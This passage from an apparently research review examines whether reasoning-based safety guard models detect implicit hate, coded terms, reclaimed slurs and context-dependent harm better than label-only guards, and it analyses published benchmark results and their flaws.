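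In Wang and colleagues' tests on four datasets, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on their own did worse than methods that added explanations or structured arguments. But those methods often make other changes too. In the branch of their method that handles indirect references, Wang and colleagues also train the classifier on its own predicted labels for the test posts, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the explanation. They warn that reasoning without outside knowledge can lead a model to invent what a post refers to, and they consider reasoning wasteful on posts whose hostility is obvious.

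The best result for structured reasoning comes from posts that combine images and text. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), one part of the system generates arguments that a post is hateful and another generates arguments that it isn't. This debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy on hard examples from 61.5% to 78.8%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the procedure must have caused the improvement. However, the debate takes far more computation than a single rationale, and GuardReasoner and RSafe don't generate arguments for both sides before giving a verdict.

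### BiasGuard beats label-only guards, with help from written rules

*BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) is the closest test of a reasoning guard on implicit hate. They built the guard from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. They used a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series to write rationales, and checked its conclusions against the correct labels. They first trained BiasGuard to imitate these rationales, then trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, much as in GuardReasoner's second stage.

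The larger model was instructed to name the group and the behavior linked to that group in its rationales, check the text against a definition of bias, and work out whether the writer was asserting the claim, reporting someone else's view, asking a rhetorical question or being sarcastic. Seven further rules covered matters such as overgeneralization and missing evidence, including one against flagging text that mentions a prejudice in order to reject it.

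The table gives accuracy, with false alarms in parentheses. Fan and colleagues define the false-alarm figure only as a ratio of wrong positive predictions. Accuracy and false alarms never add up to more than 100%, so the false-alarm figure is probably a share of all items.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab Hate Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasGuard | 73.2 (8.0) | 81.0 (1.3) | 74.0 (13.2) | 71.3 (12.5) |
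| Llama Guard 3 | 49.3 (9.4) | 34.6 (0.3) | 58.4 (22.0) | 49.1 (2.7) |
| ShieldGemma | 56.2 (0.3) | 27.3 (1.0) | 52.0 (9.6) | 23.0 (2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 (24.4) | 30.9 (3.5) | 56.8 (42.0) | 55.3 (18.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B with rules | 63.3 (12.5) | 71.1 (3.0) | 88.0 (0.4) | 68.2 (10.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 70.3 (8.9) | 45.0 (21.6) | 51.6 (46.0) | 47.2 (27.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B with rules | 70.8 (13.5) | 62.4 (8.1) | 93.6 (0.0) | 68.0 (11.2) |

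Implicit Toxicity is the most relevant column because its items require the reader to infer the writer's intention and BiasGuard didn't train on them. If false alarms are counted as a share of all items, BiasGuard missed about 18% of this set and Llama Guard 3 missed about 65%. BiasGuard's false alarms were only one point higher, so looser flagging can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that a reasoning guard can do much better on implicit harm than the usual label-only guards.

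BiasGuard's results are weaker evidence that reasoning is responsible for the improvement. Written rules alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 30.9% to 71.1% on Implicit Toxicity, closing four-fifths of the gap with BiasGuard. On SBIC, a dataset of posts with social biases, the same model with rules beat BiasGuard by 14 points. DeepSeek-R1 32B, the larger reasoning model, did no better than Llama overall when both had the rules. Without them, it wrongly flagged so many SBIC posts that its accuracy was close to chance.

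The rules include instructions to work step by step, so Llama may have written some reasoning too, which could explain part of its gain. Fan and colleagues didn't report a version of BiasGuard trained on the same examples with labels alone. Llama Guard is also smaller, and they cite the model card for its 1-billion-parameter version, which is a weak baseline for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Results differ on ToxiGen, which *When to Invoke* (2026) describes as about 274,000 machine-generated statements on 13 minority groups. BiasGuard, which was trained on part of ToxiGen, scored 73.2% on it. A label-only classifier trained on ToxiGen scored 90.3%, but fell to 41.3% on Implicit Toxicity. As with ThinkGuard, training on explanations seems to matter more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, but BiasGuard and the classifier differ in too many ways to be sure.

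Label-only guards may also contain information about implicit hate that their verdicts don't reflect. *HatePrototypes* (2025) classifies posts by comparing a model's internal representation of them with typical representations of hateful and harmless text. On SBIC, this raised Llama Guard 1B's macro F1 from 52.1 to 70.3 without generating any reasoning. Some of the gain probably comes from adapting the guard to the dataset's definition of hate, which could also explain part of the gain from written rationales.

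### Harmless posts that look hateful

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems on implicit hate in eleven languages and on harmless posts that resemble it. The harmless posts include quotations of hate speech made to condemn it, negated insults, friendly swearing and, in English, reclaimed slurs. None of the systems writes a rationale, but the results show what a reasoning guard would have to improve.

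The two strongest systems were the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard for 17 languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
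| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

PolyGuard caught 99.3% of the English implicit hate, but it also flagged 60.7% of the harmless English posts, which would make it useless for moderating a discussion about racism. Reporting only recall, as SoftHateBench's main table does, would make it look nearly perfect.

Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranks hateful posts above harmless ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English and Qwen3Guard 0.84. Individual native speakers reached 0.99 on a comparable measure. Across all eleven languages, 51 of the 55 system-language pairs scored reliably below native speakers.

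Larger models did better even without writing any reasoning. Averaged over nine languages, Qwen3Guard's ranking score rose from 0.65 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.81 with 8 billion. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin script it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers did well in both languages (0.86 and 0.92), so the posts are clear enough. Written reasoning probably can't help a guard much if it can't interpret the post.

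Reasoning might help more with posts that quote hate speech to criticize it, because the guard could first identify who holds the view. BiasGuard's instructions include this step, but Fan and colleagues don't report separate results for such posts.

The test's sentences come from templates, and most of its implicit hate states a hostile view plainly without slurs, so the test is easier than SoftHateBench. The guards were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts. All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, which sells moderation tools based on behavior rather than vocabulary, although they didn't test its products.

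In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four current general-purpose models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts) of 95.3% to 96.6% on the English version of this test, HateCheck. These scores cover the whole test, including open abuse, but they leave little room for a reasoning guard to do better on it.

### Asking a model to reason can just move its threshold

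The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) states that step-by-step prompting significantly improves results on nuanced hate speech. In its example, the model first writes down which minority the phrase "one of those people" refers to and then gives its verdict.

The evidence from Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, a study presented in Japan in March 2026, is much more mixed. They tested four chat models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Llama Guard 3 without it. On REACT, a multilingual set of posts about several target groups, average accuracy changed as follows when the models had no examples to learn from:

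| Model | Hate without profanity | Hate with profanity | Harmless with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 69% | 81% → 89% | 92% → 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% → 65% | 80% → 85% | 88% → 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 68% | 90% → 87% | 77% → 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% → 53% | 96% → 73% | 83% → 89% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 77% |

Reasoning raised Llama 3.1's detection of hate without profanity by 12 points but lowered Gemma 3's by 24. Accuracy on harmless swearing moved in the opposite direction, falling for Llama and rising for Gemma. This pattern is consistent with reasoning mostly making Llama stricter and Gemma more lenient about flagging posts. There is little sign that either model got better at telling hate from harmless text.

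A few labeled examples in the prompt helped more. They raised Llama 3.1's detection of hate without profanity to 84% with no reasoning, although its accuracy on harmless swearing fell by 10 points. When the prompt included examples, adding reasoning lowered all four models' detection of this kind of hate by 8 to 16 points.

Ye and colleagues also masked swear words in some HateCheck sentences and added them to others. Llama Guard 3's verdicts changed less than the chat models' did, but it is still not good at detecting implicit hate, since it missed 42% of the hateful REACT posts without profanity. Ye and colleagues report that reasoning often made the chat models more sensitive to profanity, mostly the smaller ones, but sometimes reduced errors in larger ones.

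The prompt may have caused some of this. It told the models to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful. A rationale that opens with "this post contains no profanity" gives the model a reason to call a politely worded attack harmless. A prompt that asked what the post implies about a group might have had a different effect. These models also weren't trained to moderate by reasoning, so the result doesn't directly apply to GuardReasoner or RSafe.

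### Fluent rationales for the wrong verdict

A rationale helps only if it includes the inference that the post leaves unsaid, and often it doesn't. *SMARTER* (2025) prints several model explanations of a Latent Hatred post that attacks diversity and dares readers to prove the writer wrong. Only one describes the post as coded disparagement of people of color. The others merely restate the verdict, and in most of them the stated reason that the post isn't hate is that it involves no prejudice against any group.

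*HateXScore* (2026) finds a similar weakness even with explicit hate. Nearly all the models it tests state a clear decision, but only some of their explanations point to the words that matter and agree with the policy. The models differ more on implicit hate, where a good explanation has to connect a phrase to a group the post may never name.

However, some disagreements with the label aren't mistakes. Schouten and colleagues had native speakers annotate Reddit comments in six languages, with the surrounding conversation in view, and found that apparent disagreements often came from different but defensible readings. A guard might explain the basic headscarf text as a summary of secular law, as some careful human readers would, and SoftHateBench would count that as a miss.

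## Can reasoning recover the meaning of euphemisms and coded terms?

Reasoning can help a guard recall what a coded term means and judge whether the writer intends that meaning, but it can't supply a meaning the guard never learned unless the surrounding text reveals it. The best evidence comes from general-purpose models and label-only guards, so it is only indirect evidence about GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard and RSafe. A rationale isn't always necessary. The label-only Qwen3Guard 4B did best on SoftHateBench's posts with a vague target group, with a recall of 70.8%.

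### What a guard has to work out about "cosmopolitan"

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* quotes a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley said that a "cosmopolitan elite" looks down on national feeling and religious faith. Some listeners would hear a reference to Jews, because "cosmopolitan" is also an old antisemitic code word for them. Hawley never mentions Jews in the speech, and his words alone can't prove whether he intended that meaning.

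A guard model can take the antisemitic meaning of "cosmopolitan" into account only if it has information about that usage. A dictionary won't provide that information, so it has to come from training data, a glossary, or enough examples of the coded use.

The guard then has to decide whether the coded meaning applies here. A travel article about a cosmopolitan city gives no reason to think so. A post about cosmopolitan bankers who secretly control the press does, because it repeats familiar stereotypes about Jews. A rationale can list such clues and weigh them, which amounts to a calculation with odds:

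odds(coded, given the context) = odds(coded) × P(context | coded) / P(context | literal).

Even in a fairly suspicious context, the harmless reading of a word can be more likely than the coded one. Suppose one in 20 uses of the word on a website is coded, so the odds that a given use is coded are 1 to 19. If the context is ten times as likely with the coded meaning as with the harmless one, the odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

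A guard model has to work out what a euphemism means and then whether the writer is using it to cause harm. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the example of "unalive", which people write instead of "kill" or "dead" to get past automated moderation. The writer may be making a threat, or may be talking about a friend's suicide on a site that penalizes the plain words.

*ToxiFrench* (2025) gives an example of a model reasoning about a post without recognizing a coded term. The post, in French, was about the cost of "teachers and Swedes". In some French online communities, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini worked through the post's subject, summary and probable meaning, and concluded that the post was a price comparison.

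### Models often know more codes than they recall

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* tested whether GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, could give the hidden meanings of 340 dog whistles. With a bare prompt, 8.5% of its answers contained the right meaning. When the prompt defined "dog whistle" and asked what the term "secretly" means, the share rose to 54.3%.

The better prompt contained no information about the term itself, so GPT-3 must already have encoded many of the meanings. This supports using reasoning guards, because a guard that has learned to check phrases for a second meaning might retrieve one it would otherwise miss. But GPT-3 got about a fifth of the terms wrong under all 12 prompts, and it did much worse on online slang (29.4% correct) than on terms from formal politics (56.0%).

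*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* gave newer models 100 sentences, half of which used a term in its coded sense. The models had to say whether a dog whistle was present, pick it out and define it. Crowd workers did the same task, choosing terms and definitions from a list. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply roughly these counts, scaled to 50 coded and 50 harmless sentences:

| | Coded sentences flagged | Right term picked out | Meaning correctly given | Harmless sentences flagged |
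|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 31 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 46 | 31 | 27 | 10 |
| Gemini with examples in the prompt | 50 | 39 | 37 | 13 |

Without examples, GPT-4 flagged 45 of the 50 coded sentences but could explain only 13. It often detected that a sentence was provocative but pointed to the wrong words. A guard that does this can label a sentence correctly without interpreting the coded term, and it would probably miss the same term in a politely worded sentence. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones probably recognize more of the terms.

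Enough examples of a term can make up for a model's missing knowledge of it. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 to define terms from two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront, and had experts check the answers. With only the term and a general definition of in-group language, the model got 44.7% of the Incels terms right. A single post containing the term helped only slightly, but with ten posts and instructions that named the forum and its ideology, the model got 90.3% right.

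On Stormfront, giving the model ten posts brought the share to 73.5%. Its members use more acronyms and symbols, and context doesn't reveal what the letters of an acronym stand for. Examples can also mislead the model. The forum's users use "apache" in a transphobic joke, but all ten posts the model received were about actual helicopters.

GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard and RSafe normally receive a single conversation, which may contain the term only once, so their task differs from reasoning over ten posts. An operator could search for other recent posts with an unfamiliar term and add them to the input, but this could also cause more false positives. In a separate test, de Kock and colleagues asked models whether a word belonged to a forum's in-group language. Example posts raised recall for most models but lowered precision, perhaps because the models became more likely to label any word from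 an extremist forum as in-group language.

### Choosing between the coded and literal meanings

Models are much better at judging whether a term is used in its coded sense when they are told what that sense is. In the *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* test that supplies the coded meaning, GPT-4 labeled up to ten sentences at a time and explained each label. To reduce chance errors, the researchers repeated the task and kept only the labels that never changed. At best, 96.2% of the sentences that GPT-4 labeled as coded really were, although this rule also discarded some coded sentences. The test had no version without explanations, so it doesn't show whether writing them helped.

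The researchers then ran the method on 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress, each containing a term from the glossary. It selected 16,550 as coded. In a manual check of 400 of these, 85.3% fit the glossary's definition. The figure rose to 89.4% when they included terms used with a coded meaning that the glossary doesn't list. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users apply it to liberals.

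Most of the remaining errors involved people discussing the coded meaning. For example, in 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared the US campaign against terrorists would become a war on Islam. She used "terrorist" with its coded association in mind, but she was criticizing that association. BiasGuard checks whose view a text expresses, which might catch this kind of error.

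A guard also shouldn't flag every glossary term it finds, because even if the method missed half of the coded passages, about two-thirds of the 100,000 would still be harmless. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* warns that "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" usually have no antisemitic meaning, and that its glossary includes words from the targeted groups, such as "baby mama" from African American English.

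### Six ways of encoding hate

A glossary lists particular terms, so it soon goes out of date. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, tried a more general hint by telling models how people encode hate. They define six strategies:

- **Abbreviation:** a few letters stand for a group or slogan.
- **Metaphor:** the writer compares a group to something else, often an animal.
- **Irony:** the intended meaning contradicts the surface one. In Chinese, "little fairy" began as a compliment and is now a common insult for women.
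- **Pun:** a harmless word stands in for an offensive one that sounds like it.
- **Idiom:** the writer uses an informal expression, often from a regional dialect.
- **Argot:** the writer uses a community's own vocabulary, which outsiders may not understand.

Wei and colleagues used these hints in two ways. In the first, they put the names, explanations or examples of the strategies into a prompt and asked a chat model whether a post was implicit hate or neutral. In the second, the chat model only processed the post and the hints. A simple classifier (logistic regression), trained on labeled posts, then predicted the label from the model's internal activations.

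The study tested three chat models on one Chinese and two English datasets. The table gives F1 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. The last column gives the score for flagging every post, calculated from the share of hateful posts in each dataset.

| Dataset | Prompt, no hints | Prompt, best hints | Classifier, no hints | Classifier, best hints | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
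| ToxiCN (Chinese) | 66.3 | 65.0 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 67 |
| Latent Hatred | 33.3 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 52 |
| ISHate | 11.9 | 12.7 | 65.7 | 70.6 | 12 |

On ISHate, the prompted model did hardly better than if it had flagged everything, and on the other two datasets it did worse than that. It was apparently too weak at the task for its scores to be much evidence of how useful the hints are.

The classifier is more informative, but "best hints" means the best of 21 versions, some of which would beat the baseline by luck. One fixed version, which combines the post with each strategy's name in turn and averages the results, gained 1.4 points on ToxiCN, 6.1 on Latent Hatred and nothing on ISHate. So the hints probably help a little, at least on some data.

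Neither method has the model write out its reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest trying written reasoning for posts with several encodings, which were hardest for their models. They also found that longer hints could make a model overcorrect. In one case, a model labeled a harmless comment hateful because it contained a Chinese abbreviation equivalent to "LOL". The hint that abbreviations can hide hate had led the model to flag one it apparently couldn't interpret.

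### HateGuard's updated prompts

HateGuard, an early system first described in December 2023, combined reasoning with a regularly updated list of terms (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). Moderators collect a few posts at the start of a new wave of hate, and software extracts new insults and target groups and adds them to a prompt. GPT-4 then answers a chain of questions about whether the post mentions a group or person, whether it contains derogatory words and, if so, whether those words refer to that target and incite hate against it.

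The researchers tested HateGuard on 4,000 labeled tweets about COVID-19, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For each quarter, HateGuard's prompt used 10 to 20 sample tweets from the first month. The two trained classifiers learned first from ordinary hate-speech data and then from each past quarter's tweets. The table combines the results for all three events.

| | Accuracy, January–March | Recall, January–March | Accuracy, October–December | Recall, October–December |
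|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateGuard | 95% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| BERT-base | 74% | 34% | 83% | 80% |
| Tweet-NLP | 70% | 23% | 83% | 80% |

HateGuard's advantage was largest at the start, when the classifiers had seen none of the new material. Platforms most need help then, because collecting and labeling a large training set can take months.

GPT-4 is also far larger than either classifier, so a better test of the method is to compare HateGuard with GPT-4 given a plain prompt that asks whether a comment is hateful. Averaged over six topics, recall was about 90% for the plain prompt and 93% for HateGuard. The main difference was that HateGuard raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 94% compared with 75% for the plain prompt. GPT-4 could evidently recognize most of the hate without a list of new terms, perhaps because its training data already covered much of 2020 and 2021.

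That would fit the idea that reasoning helps with the second step, but the plain prompt lacked both the questions and the new terms, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The labels also gave HateGuard an advantage, because annotators were instructed to look for a target, then for derogatory language, then for a link between the two, which is nearly the same procedure HateGuard uses.

Many of the new terms were also easy to understand on first reading, such as "maskhole", an insult for people who refused to wear masks. HateGuard's second question is whether a post contains derogatory words, and "cosmopolitan" isn't derogatory on its face. GPT-4 would probably answer "no" and clear the post unless a moderator had already added the word to the list.

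Later studies of other systems suggest that giving a system relevant information helps more than asking it to reason. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a few labeled examples helped more than step-by-step prompting, and example posts also brought large gains in de Kock and colleagues' tests. But work on reclaimed slurs shows that supplying a definition doesn't reliably improve judgment.

### Reclaimed slurs and other false alarms

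Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with affection or pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested guards and general-purpose models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, women and gay men. At least five members of the targeted group had annotated each post, and a majority judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

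WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Llama Guard 3 usually categorized posts as hate, whether the use was reclaimed or hostile. Across all the systems, agreement with the annotators ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts, which improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3. The rationales changed more consistently than the verdicts. Models began to write about "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", words from the definition, and dropped more specific observations, such as that a post sounded playful. An operator who read only the rationales might think the models had become much better at the task.

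ShieldGemma also improved, although it writes no rationale. Adding a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed language raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on hostile ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to more lenient scoring overall, but the larger drop on reclaimed posts suggests that ShieldGemma may also have distinguished them from hostile posts slightly better. An operator could try adding the same sentence or a glossary to RSafe's policy, but could not do this with GuardReasoner.

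Guards can also react to the mere mention of a group. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on web sentences that older filters had flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard, with its reasoning mode off, flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. On a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guards flagged. This sample deliberately included many disagreements, and the annotators were deciding what to remove from a text collection, so the 91.3% isn't an ordinary false-alarm rate.

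The reclaimed-slur test was unfair in one respect. A post that reclaims a slur could be an insult if an outsider wrote it. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, but the guards were given only the post.

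## Do reasoning guards judge content better when harm depends on context?

Reasoning probably helps a guard follow a policy that conflicts with what it learned in training. There is little evidence that it helps with other kinds of context, partly because guards often don't receive the facts that determine whether content is harmful. For example, GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard and RSafe have no place in their input for who is asking or where the system runs, and reasoning can't supply this missing information.

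### What each guard receives

Whether a message is harmful can depend on the question it answers, on earlier turns of the conversation, on who is asking and where, or on the policy in force. The guards differ in which of these they receive:

| Guard | Prompt, when judging a response | Earlier turns | Who is asking, and where | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Yes | No separate place | No | No |
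| ThinkGuard | Yes | Possible, but it trained on single exchanges | No | Yes |
| RSafe | Yes | No separate place | No | Yes |
| Llama Guard | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | Yes | No separate place | No | One rule at a time |

In the input format that Zheng and colleagues print, RSafe takes one user message and, if it is judging a response, one reply. An operator could paste earlier turns into the same space, but there are no instructions for how to read them.

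An operator who knows the setting can often describe it in a rule. For example, a hospital could add a line to RSafe's policy saying that questions about lethal doses are acceptable because only medical staff use the service. GuardReasoner has no policy to edit, so the hospital would have to put that line in the conversation, where the guard might treat it as something the user wrote.

### Replies that are harmful because of the question

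Advice on making a car look like a police vehicle is fine if the user is building a film prop, but dangerous if the user has just asked how to make other drivers pull over. A guard that received only the reply couldn't tell the two cases apart. Wen and colleagues introduce ThinkGuard with an example where it catches a risk that Llama Guard misclassified. They attribute this to the explanations in ThinkGuard's training data.

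One chosen example can't show which guard is better, though. Suppose two guards each judge 80% of BeaverTails' 3,021 exchanges correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Each guard would be right where the other is wrong on 16% of the exchanges, or about 483, so the developers of either guard could choose from hundreds of examples that favor theirs.

Another exchange in the same paper seems to favor label-only guards. A user wants to shout something racist on a street corner but can't think what to say. The assistant suggests just trying it, as long as it involves no personal insults. The reply contains no hostile words and is harmful only because it encourages the user, yet WildGuard, which writes no rationale, labeled it harmful. WildGuard may have connected the reply to the question, or it may have only reacted to the word "racist" in the prompt.

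A proper test would put the same reply after an innocent prompt and a dangerous one, and count how often the guard judges both correctly. BeaverTails doesn't pair its items this way, but it does include the prompt with every reply. If training on explanations made a guard much better at connecting the two, its BeaverTails score should rise. The comparison with label-only training showed that it fell slightly. However, many BeaverTails replies are openly harmful, so the average could hide an improvement on the few whose harm depends on the prompt.

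### RSafe with a different list of harms

Zheng and colleagues tested a change of policy more directly. They ran RSafe on the prompts in WildGuardTest twice, first with its usual 18 categories and then with the benchmark's own. RSafe had not trained on this dataset. The F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Guard | All prompts | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.2 | 59.5 | 31.4 |
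| Llama Guard | 77.2 | 87.2 | 60.9 |
| RSafe, usual categories | 77.2 | 84.5 | 66.8 |
| RSafe, benchmark's categories | 82.3 | 89.9 | 71.7 |

The adversarial prompts are disguised requests, and some of the requests underneath are harmless. Combining F1 with the reported accuracy, as before, gives approximate counts:

| Guard | Plain: harmful caught (of 412) | Plain: false alarms (of 489) | Adversarial: harmful caught (of 337) | Adversarial: false alarms (of 451) |
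|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 328 | 13 | 159 | 26 |
| RSafe, usual categories | 317 | 21 | 175 | 12 |
| RSafe, benchmark's categories | 357 | 25 | 209 | 36 |

With its usual categories, RSafe has the same overall F1 as Llama Guard. On adversarial prompts, RSafe caught about 16 more harmful requests and raised about half as many false alarms, but on plain prompts it caught slightly fewer harmful requests and raised slightly more false alarms.

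A rationale could plausibly help with a disguised request, because the guard can first state what the user is really asking for and then judge that. But RSafe and Llama Guard also have different base models and training data, and either difference could explain the result. RSafe's training data included ToxicChat prompts, some of which are real jailbreaks.

The benchmark's categories clearly helped RSafe on plain prompts, where it caught about 40 more harmful requests and raised only about 4 more false alarms. On adversarial prompts, it caught about 33 more harmful requests but raised about 24 more false alarms, so part of that gain came from stricter flagging.

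Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did not receive the benchmark's categories. Llama Guard, like RSafe, reads its policy from the input, so it might have gained as much from them. Zheng and colleagues report no result for a label-only version of RSafe with these categories. RSafe's 5-point gain therefore shows that the right policy matters, but not that a guard has to reason to use it.

### The ski lodge, Superman and a parallel universe

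Zheng and colleagues use three examples to argue that RSafe can handle harms that a fixed list misses. None of them is very convincing.

The first example, the ski-lodge request, falls outside ShieldGemma's four categories. If that is why ShieldGemma fails to flag it, the problem is the policy rather than the guard's judgment, since a perfect guard with the same categories would also let the request through.

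RSafe's list does include non-violent crime, and RSafe trained on other examples from Aegis, the dataset that contains the lodge request. Zheng and colleagues don't print RSafe's verdict on the request, so the example shows only that ShieldGemma missed it. A fair comparison would give both guards the same list. With only ShieldGemma's four categories, RSafe would be wrong to flag the request. The request's label may also be debatable, since the reported agreement between Aegis annotators is only 74%.

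In the next example, a user asks for the home address of Clark Kent, who is Superman. WildGuardTest labels this as a request for private information, so a guard gets credit only for flagging it. The request looks harmless, because Clark Kent is fictional and has no privacy to violate. When given the benchmark's categories, RSafe mentions in its rationale that he is fictional, but still classifies the request as a privacy violation and outputs "unsafe".

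The paper also prints "unsafe" for RSafe with its usual categories, although that may be a misprint. If it isn't, changing the policy made no difference to the verdict. If it is a misprint for "safe", the new policy turned a sensible verdict into a false alarm, and the benchmark counted this as an improvement.

Zheng and colleagues' explanation for the difference is also wrong. They say private information is missing from RSafe's usual list, but the list they print includes "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information).

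The last example has the same problem. A user describes a parallel universe in which climate change is a fabrication and asks for out-of-context quotes from leading figures denying that climate change exists. With its usual categories, RSafe labeled this "safe", and Zheng and colleagues again blame a missing category. But the usual list includes misinformation, and RSafe's rationale covered it, concluding that a fictional study doesn't promote misinformation in the real world.

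With the benchmark's categories, it output "unsafe", which is the better verdict if the user plans to pass the quotes off as real. But the rationale is muddled. It includes a concern that the request might reinforce stereotypes about climate change deniers, and it describes the user's intent as seemingly educational just before the "unsafe" verdict. The two versions differed on whether a fictional setting excuses the request, which is a real question of context, but the new list didn't supply a missing rule.

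Some of the benchmark's categories do seem to be new to RSafe, such as cyberattacks and sensitive information about organizations. Examples from those categories would have been better evidence.

### Policies that contradict a guard's training

The strongest evidence for reasoning is still the result on CoSA, which tests guards on policies that may contradict their training. Sreedhar and colleagues found that full rationales raised the score by 6.4 points. The score with rationales had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across four rounds of sampling, so random variation in the guard's answers is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The trend was the same with a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B.

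The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 82.2 on CoSA before guard training and 81.8 after training on labels alone, so the labels didn't make it better at following unusual policies. Another 8-billion-parameter Llama, which DeepSeek had trained to reason about general problems, also scored 82.2. General reasoning ability evidently wasn't enough, and the score improved only when the model was trained on safety rationales.

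Training with changing rules also helped. Sreedhar and colleagues added conversations with instructions on which topics the assistant could and couldn't discuss. This raised one reasoning guard's F1 on CoSA from 86.2 to 90.9, a gain nearly as large as the one from rationales. A label-only guard trained on such data might benefit just as much, but their main results don't include one.

Some guards have the more basic problem of not receiving the policy. WildGuard scored 60.4 on DynaGuardrail, the other test with custom policies. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the weak results of guards like WildGuard to not being given a policy. Their own label-only guard, trained on WildGuard's data, scored 87.1. GuardReasoner doesn't take a policy either, so it would probably struggle on this test too.

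Models often keep applying the old policy even when they receive a new one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten general-purpose models and three guards. Two of the guards, Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, output only a label. The third, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is built on a reasoning model.

The main test applied three policies to the same 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The standard policy allowed neutral information about sensitive topics. Policy A allowed any mention of self-harm but banned all sexual content. Policy B banned any mention of the listed topics, however neutral, so even a question about where to find help for self-harm counted as unsafe.

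On average, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. This suggests that their verdicts came mostly from training, which the standard policy happened to match.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the numbers 1 and 2. The table gives balanced accuracy on the prompts:

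| Policy | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| B | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Under policy A, numeric labels eliminated the drop in accuracy. The models could evidently apply the rules, but their training interfered when they had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" against it. Numeric labels did not reliably help, though. When the models judged responses as well as prompts, the labels lowered accuracy under policy B from 68.4% to 49.4%.

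A rationale might have a similar effect to the numbers, because a guard that first writes down the unusual rule may be more likely to apply it. This would fit the CoSA result, but Alloula and colleagues didn't test it. They told every model to give only its verdict. Some of the reasoning models may still have reasoned before answering, but they didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning.

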